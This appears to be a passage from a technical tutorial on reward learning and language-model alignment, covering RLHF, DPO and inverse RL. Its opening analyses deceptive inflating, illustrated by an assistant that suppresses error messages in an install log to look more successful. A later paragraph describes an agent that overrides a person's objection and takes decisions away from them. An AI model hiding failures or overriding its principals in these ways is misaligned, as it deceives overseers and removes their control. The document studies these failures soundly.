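Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, analyse this problem for people who compare trajectories. They assume that a person who sees only observations forms a belief about what happened and judges by the return expected under that belief. Standard reward learning then recovers the return a trajectory appears to have, and the agent maximises appearances. If observations are deterministic and the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must do at least one of two things:

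- *Deceptive inflating* makes people overestimate its performance by more, on average, than they would overestimate the best policy.
- *Overjustification* gives up true return to make people underestimate it less.

For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned policy's apparent return is at least as high as the best policy's, but its true return is lower, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. The learned policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, or a smaller average underestimate.

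In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a person reads the log. A visible failure has a reward of −5, and a failure whose error message the assistant suppressed has a reward of −10. If the assistant hides the failure, the log looks the same as if it had never tried. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than showing it whenever the person thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 50%. A more suspicious person can cause a different problem. If the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the assistant shouldn't try, not trying looks like hiding a failure, so the assistant tries anyway to show that it isn't hiding one.

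Another example shows how much reward each behaviour loses. An installation succeeds 80% of the time, with a reward of 5 for success and −1 for failure, so trying it is worth 3.8 on average. The default log mentions only failures. If a person who sees no message is more than 60% confident that the installation succeeded, they reward an assistant that did nothing, which loses the whole 3.8. If the person is less confident, the assistant turns on detailed logging to prove its success. The logging lowers the reward for a success by 1, so the loss is 0.8 on average.

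A learner that knows what the person sees and believes can sometimes avoid these failures. In the logging example, Lang and colleagues prove that the person's comparisons then determine every trajectory's return up to a constant. They also prove that in such cases a small enough error in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return, which is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst cases. But in the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The person's choices reveal only the average reward of the two cases, so the learner may still conclude that suppressing messages is good.

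Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model an evaluator's beliefs about a few features instead of beliefs about entire trajectories. They cite a case where evaluators thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their praise to grasping, which is what they liked.

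For the courier, the features are minutes and crossings. If the householder believes a trip took one minute with no crossing and rates it −1, the learner can infer that a = 1. It learns nothing about b if the householder never suspects a crossing. If the householder finds footprints after another one-minute trip and rates it −6, the learner can also infer that b = 5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the teacher's beliefs cover the feature combinations that can occur. Since nobody has a list of the features a person uses, they suggest using large AI models to build a flexible substitute, though this is still only a proposal.

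### Teachers who picture a different task

The householder can see the whole garden but wrongly thinks the gate is locked, and plans accordingly. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call such a simplified or mistaken picture of a task a *construal*. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building that she thinks is closed. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the city wrongly concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

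The proposed remedy is to infer the reward and the teacher's construal together. Suppose the courier's learner is given a = 1, starts with even odds between b = 1 and b = 5, and assigns a 10% chance that the householder believes the gate is locked. It then observes 100 walks along the path and no crossings. With β = 1, a learner that ignores the householder's possible belief about the gate becomes almost certain that b = 5, while the joint learner still assigns a probability of 0.48 to b = 1. Even with b = 5, a noisy householder who thought the gate was open would have had less than a 1% chance of never crossing, so the lack of crossings suggests that the householder believes it is locked. The path is still the better choice at these odds, but the courier now has a reason to ask about the gate.

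Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much ignoring the construal can matter:

gap in return ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · (largest difference between the real and imagined transition probabilities)

The difference is 2 when the teacher is certain that an open gate is locked. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore informative only when the teacher's beliefs about the environment are nearly right.

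In simulations, a demonstrator walked through three mazes with two goals. Some obstacles had openings that certain demonstrators didn't notice, so in two of the mazes they saw no way to reach their preferred goal. Ordinary IRL inferred with high confidence that these demonstrators preferred the goal they visited more often, while the joint model inferred the right preference. When the demonstrator did notice the openings, the two methods did about equally well.

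Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people, whose judgements matched the joint model more closely. But the questions were about whether the walker had realised that the openings were passable, so they may have prompted people to think about construals.

The same kind of error can affect an explicit request. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a person who asks a robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot used the poor leaves within reach, it would fulfil the literal request, but the person wouldn't get the tea they wanted.

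They call a stated goal misaligned if some plan achieves it without achieving the person's real goal. The robot can work out what state the person expected by simulating the instructions in the world as the person imagines it. The real goal is only part of that expected state, which includes both using good leaves and using a ladder, so the robot has to ask which parts matter. Asking only "Is that everything you want?" wouldn't work, because people don't mention conditions they can't imagine being violated.

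### Choosing which teacher to ask

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative, because how often a teacher errs shows how strong the preference is. Suppose a = 1 and the learner wants to know whether b is 3 or 5. A teacher with β = 0.5 prefers the path 62% of the time if b = 3 and 82% if b = 5, whereas one with β = 10 almost never errs in either case.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, built a method that asks whichever teacher is expected to improve the learner's estimate most. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. The method learned the reward more accurately than methods that always asked the most reliable teacher or chose one at random. It began with reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain.

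The method assumes that all teachers want the same thing and that the learner knows each one's β. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless doesn't fully apply here, because it relies on the error rescaling the entire reward. If the learner already knows from another teacher that a = 1 and mistakes a β of 0.5 for 1, it will infer from the 82% that b = 3.5 instead of 5.

### Which output suffers most

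A copied policy needs no explanation of the teacher's behaviour. Its regret is the teacher's own plus whatever the copying adds, whereas a reward learned under a wrong model can lead to mistakes the teacher never makes:

| Error in the model of the teacher | Copying the teacher's own behaviour | Optimising the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher wrongly believes the gate is locked | Regret of 1 per trip | Regret of 1 per trip |
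| The teacher can't see the lawn when rating trips | No regret | Regret of 3 per trip |
| The learner mistakes a means for an end | 0.97 per minute | −1 per minute |

The comparison favours copying because the teachers in the last two rows can do the task well themselves. Copying isn't available for a backflip, which people can judge but not perform.

The locked gate can also cause a new mistake when the courier moves to another garden. Suppose a neighbouring garden has a five-minute path and a gate that is visibly open. The householder with b = 1 would cross the lawn there. A courier that had inferred b = 20 from the first garden would take the path, with a regret of 3. A policy copied from the first garden would probably do the same, so copying has no advantage here. But the courier learned a reward mainly so that it could adapt to new gardens, and the wrong value of b prevents that.

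An agent that stays uncertain about the reward is still vulnerable if it is certain about the planner. Suppose the householder has b = 5 and objects when the courier heads for the lawn. A courier convinced that the householder is mistaken about the gate may treat the objection as part of the same mistake and cross anyway, with a regret of 3. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this problem can arise even when the agent is right about the person's irrationality. If people pursue their own preferences badly, an agent that maximises those preferences has a reason to take decisions away from them.

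## Whether language models should be trained through a learned reward

Developers of language models have to choose between a policy and a reward function in practice. They can train a model directly on human data, or they can train a reward function first and then use it to train the model. The underlying problem is an MDP\R with unusually simple dynamics. Sun and van der Schaar describe its components as follows:

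| Component | In text generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The text so far, including the prompt | "The color of the sky" |
| Actions | The next token, which is a word or part of a word | "is" |
| Transitions | The token joins the end of the text | "The color of the sky is" |
| Starting distribution | The prompts that users send | |
| Discount factor | 1 if length doesn't matter, lower to favour short answers | At γ = 1, correct answers of 300 and 300,000 tokens are worth the same |
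| Reward | Missing | |

For a language model, the transitions are known exactly, since adding a given token to a text always has the same result, but the reward for finishing a sentence with a word such as "blue" is unknown.

For mathematics and code, a program can supply much of the missing reward by comparing an answer with a stored solution or running code against tests. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek used such checks to train its reasoning model R1. One reproduction of R1 gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one, and adds or subtracts 1 for the format. But R1-Zero, a version that learned only from rules like these, wrote poorly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added later stages that used demonstrations and preferences. The tutorial's example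 of a task that needs human data is explaining how to email a professor about a late assignment, because no simple rule can score the answer.

### Three routes from human data to a policy

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies behaviour cloning to text. A person writes a good answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is Christiano and colleagues' method applied to text, usually starting from a model already trained with SFT. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a network called the *reward model* learns to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number for a whole answer.

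The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer and may be wrong about others. The reinforcement learning stage therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* π_ref, usually the SFT model. The objective to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward of answer y to prompt x, and KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. Most papers write β for the weight λ, but β already stands for the teacher's reliability, which is 1 in what follows.

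Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in 2023. It goes from comparisons to a policy without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the solution to RLHF's penalised problem. For any reward function r, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z(x) is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer. However, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

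r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, and the noisy-choice model needs only that difference. DPO therefore puts this formula into the reward model's training loss and trains the policy itself to minimise

−log σ(λ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − λ log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

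Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one clear and one rambling. The reference model gives the clear answer 20% of the time. The teacher prefers it in 73% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by 1. With λ = 0.5, RLHF's optimal policy gives the clear answer a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and the rambling one a weight of 0.8, so it gives the clear answer 65% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when λ times the change in the log-odds equals 1. The odds of the clear answer therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² = 1.85, which also corresponds to a probability of 65%.

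The best policy under the teacher's reward would always give the clear answer, so both methods have a regret of 0.35. The penalty causes this loss, but it also gives some protection against errors in the learned reward.

### Why both routes should give the same policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy whenever training finds the exact optimum, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the network can represent the policies that fit best.

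The proof is simplest without a reference model. Every policy defines a reward for a complete answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the answer's tokens. If the reward model can express exactly these rewards, the reward that best predicts the comparisons is log π̂ for some policy π̂. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then returns the policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂ again. Direct training on the comparisons would have found π̂ in one step.

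The result agrees with the principle in information theory that processing data can't add information to it. A reward model contains at most the information in the comparisons it was trained on, and the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgements.

### Where direct optimisation goes wrong

The proof assumes that only one policy fits best. This assumption fails when the comparisons leave some answers out, because DPO's loss depends only on the odds between the two answers in each pair. Suppose the example also had a third answer that the reference model never gives and nobody has compared. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time, the clear one 6.5% and the rambling one 3.5% has practically the same DPO loss as the policy above. RLHF can't return this policy, because its penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model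 never gives. Zeng and colleagues report a similar example in their tutorial and conclude that DPO is unsuitable when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see a problem even with two answers. With λ = 1, the penalty is strong enough that the optimal policy gives the clear answer only 40% of the time, although the teacher prefers it. They prove that the optimum prefers the teacher's choice only if

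log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / λ

In the example, λ has to be below 0.72. They argue that when this condition fails, DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model rather than agreement with people.

The example supports only part of this argument. With unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss at λ = 1 is lowest at 40%, where RLHF also ends up, so a poor reference model harms both methods equally. But Yang and colleagues are right that a falling loss is weak evidence of success. A model that moves from 20% to 30% has lowered its DPO loss but still usually gives the answer the teacher likes less. They add a constraint that pushes the preferred answer's probability above the other's.

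### The gap that remains

DPO has practical advantages, since it needs no reward model in memory and doesn't generate answers during training. But Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always used the two-stage procedure. The October 2026 tutorial concludes that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model. Part of its evidence is a 2024 comparison on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, in which GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties.

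Such comparisons usually change several things at once, including the optimiser. Swamy and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that matched the conditions of their theorem as closely as possible. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. For the direct route, they ran DPO on the comparisons. The two-stage route had these steps:

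1. Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding only one layer.
2. Have the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and pair the one the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest.
3. Run DPO on the new pairs, with the same settings as before.

This "online DPO" replaces ordinary reinforcement learning, so the two routes differ only in their training pairs. When GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts, the two-stage route had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Online DPO also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human data. It also scored better on the training objective, which combines fit to the human comparisons with the penalty, so the gap isn't only a result of using GPT-4o as the judge.

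Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence that none is sufficient:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own answers is valuable in itself | A reward model that learned from the old comparisons supplies the labels, so the new pairs add no information |
| DPO fails to stay close to the reference model | Both routes used the same penalty |
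| Extra pairs make the optimisation easier, as extra clues make a Sudoku easier | Nearly tripling the number of pairs for online DPO barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The gain remained when every training answer came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to new answers | They do, but they also predict familiar comparisons better, and this needs explaining too |

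They don't claim that these factors have no effect, and their tests cover one task and one family of models.

### Judging and writing

One argument for training through a learned reward is the *generation–verification gap*, which means that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a learner can tell what a good run is from a few examples that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but to learn the policy from examples, it has to see which way to go at every cell. Ng and Russell's case for rewards as succinct descriptions of a task rests on the same idea.

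It isn't obvious that this should matter when the judge and the writer are networks of the same size, since there are then as many possible judges as writers. Swamy and colleagues rely on the observation that large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The first stage therefore finds a fairly simple reward function, and the second considers only policies that are optimal for such functions, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid the difficulty, because each token's score has to account for everything that might follow, like a Q-value, so learning the scores amounts to learning the policy.

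One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the language model were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing, and they tested this in two ways:

- **Shorter answers:** With summaries of only two words, there is little to plan. Online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one point.
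- **A more complicated judge:** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know that text for every post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

Both predictions held, but each result has a simpler possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the human summary, so it may be too inaccurate to help.

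The explanation would be weaker if the two-stage route had a clear advantage on a task where judging is as hard as writing. It would also be weaker if the gap lasted even with enough comparisons to determine the right policy everywhere, because a simpler judge should then provide no further benefit. Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger gap on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by agents, so finding no gap there would count against their view.

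Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, give further evidence that the judge matters. They trained a "golden" reward model to both label the comparisons and score the results, so the reward that defined success was known. With Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, three rounds of online DPO beat ordinary DPO. A separately trained preference model also matched the golden model's preference probabilities more closely than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, and was more accurate on newly generated answers.

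They then gave this advantage to direct training. Their method, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the comparisons, then runs DPO on the same pairs with labels softened using that model's estimates. In the two-answer example, a single comparison shows only that the clear answer won, and the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the odds grow without limit. With a label of 0.73, the loss is lowest at finite odds. On standard chat benchmarks, DP3O performed about as well as online DPO and took about 42% less training time.

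This suggests that much of the advantage comes from learning a separate model to score answers, and doesn't require the language model to train on its own answers. Direct training caught up, but only with a learned preference model.

That model doesn't have to be a reward function. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no reward function can predict all three majority choices. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from the effect of the penalty. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. According to the tutorial, the method won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model on a summarisation task.

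### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Language models are normally trained to copy demonstrations, while a reward is learned from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning can learn a reward from demonstrations too. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues formulate this as finding the reward for which the policy that maximises it, minus a penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable. Supervised fine-tuning also maximises the probability of the demonstrations, but doesn't require the policy to be optimal for any reward.

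If the reward can be any function, this requirement rules out almost nothing. Any policy π that can give the same answers as π_ref, whatever their probabilities, is optimal for the reward λ log(π/π_ref). An advantage over SFT must therefore come from restricting the reward or from the way training finds it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of an IRL method and implicitly learns a reward for every token. They extracted this reward from an SFT model and used it to train the model further with reinforcement learning, which improved its scores on instruction-following benchmarks.

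In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own answers, then train the language model to score higher on that reward model, and repeat. In a summarisation test, they started with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already learned from 10,000 demonstrations. Its win rate against the much larger model that wrote the demonstrations rose from 24% to 33%. In a dialogue test, a Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, rose from 5.37 after SFT to 6.60.

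The dialogue test used self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) for comparison. SPIN also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers, but it applies DPO directly to the pairs. It scored 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified form of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average, so contrasting demonstrations with a model's own output does not by itself guarantee an improvement. The summarisation result also depends indirectly on human preferences, because the larger model had been trained with RLHF.

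*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), which computes the reward from only eight features of each answer: its length, a set of topic proportions, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to an answer being a demonstration. Researchers can inspect the classifier's weights, as they can Ziebart and colleagues' road costs.

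Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with separate demonstrations for adults and children. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table gives win rates without ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
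| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – |

With plenty of demonstrations, copying them was better than using them only to learn a reward, but doing both was better still. The combined method's lead over SFT followed by DPO was small, and the 95% intervals overlap. With a Gemma model, SFT followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%, so learning how to weight the features doesn't always help. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so the results don't show how well the method learns from people.

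The tutorial combines demonstrations and comparisons in a single problem, *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF). The learner chooses the reward that maximises

γ_D × (log-probability of the demonstrations under the reward's optimal policy) + α × (fit to the comparisons)

where γ_D and α set how much each kind of data counts. With γ_D = 0, this is ordinary RLHF. Otherwise training alternates between the reward and the policy, because the first term depends on the policy. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, AIHF's reward was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a standard reward model and 51.2% for the implicit reward of a DPO model. The gain over the standard reward model came mainly from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

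### Win rates and the latent reward

Most of these comparisons use a language model as the judge, so a higher win rate means that the judge chose those answers more often. An average can also hide a failure that matters to the teacher. In the dialogue test by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, the reward learned from demonstrations raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 55.9% to 69.8%, but accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the level of random guessing.

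A high learned reward is even weaker evidence. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the post-SFT training with a PARED reward fitted once and never updated. That reward favoured long answers, because length had helped distinguish the demonstrations from the model's first attempts. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the model's answers above real demonstrations in about 92% of pairs, but the win rate against the original model was only 58%. Refitting the reward as the model changed kept answers near 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table.

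Zhang and colleagues' experiment uses a golden reward model in place of the latent reward, so it comes closer than the others to measuring alignment. But its simulated teacher follows the noisy-choice model exactly. If a real teacher doesn't, RLHF and DPO can end up with the same error, because both fit that model to the same comparisons.

When the teacher's ratings are wrong, a method that optimises the comparisons better, as the two-stage route did with the Pythia models, can do worse by the latent reward. The householder who can't see the lawn rates a crossing −1 and the path −3, although a crossing really returns −6. Suppose the reference courier crosses on half of its trips, for a regret of 1.5. With λ = 1, the optimum for both RLHF and DPO is to cross on 88% of trips, for a regret of 2.6. If DPO stopped short at 70%, its regret would be 2.1.
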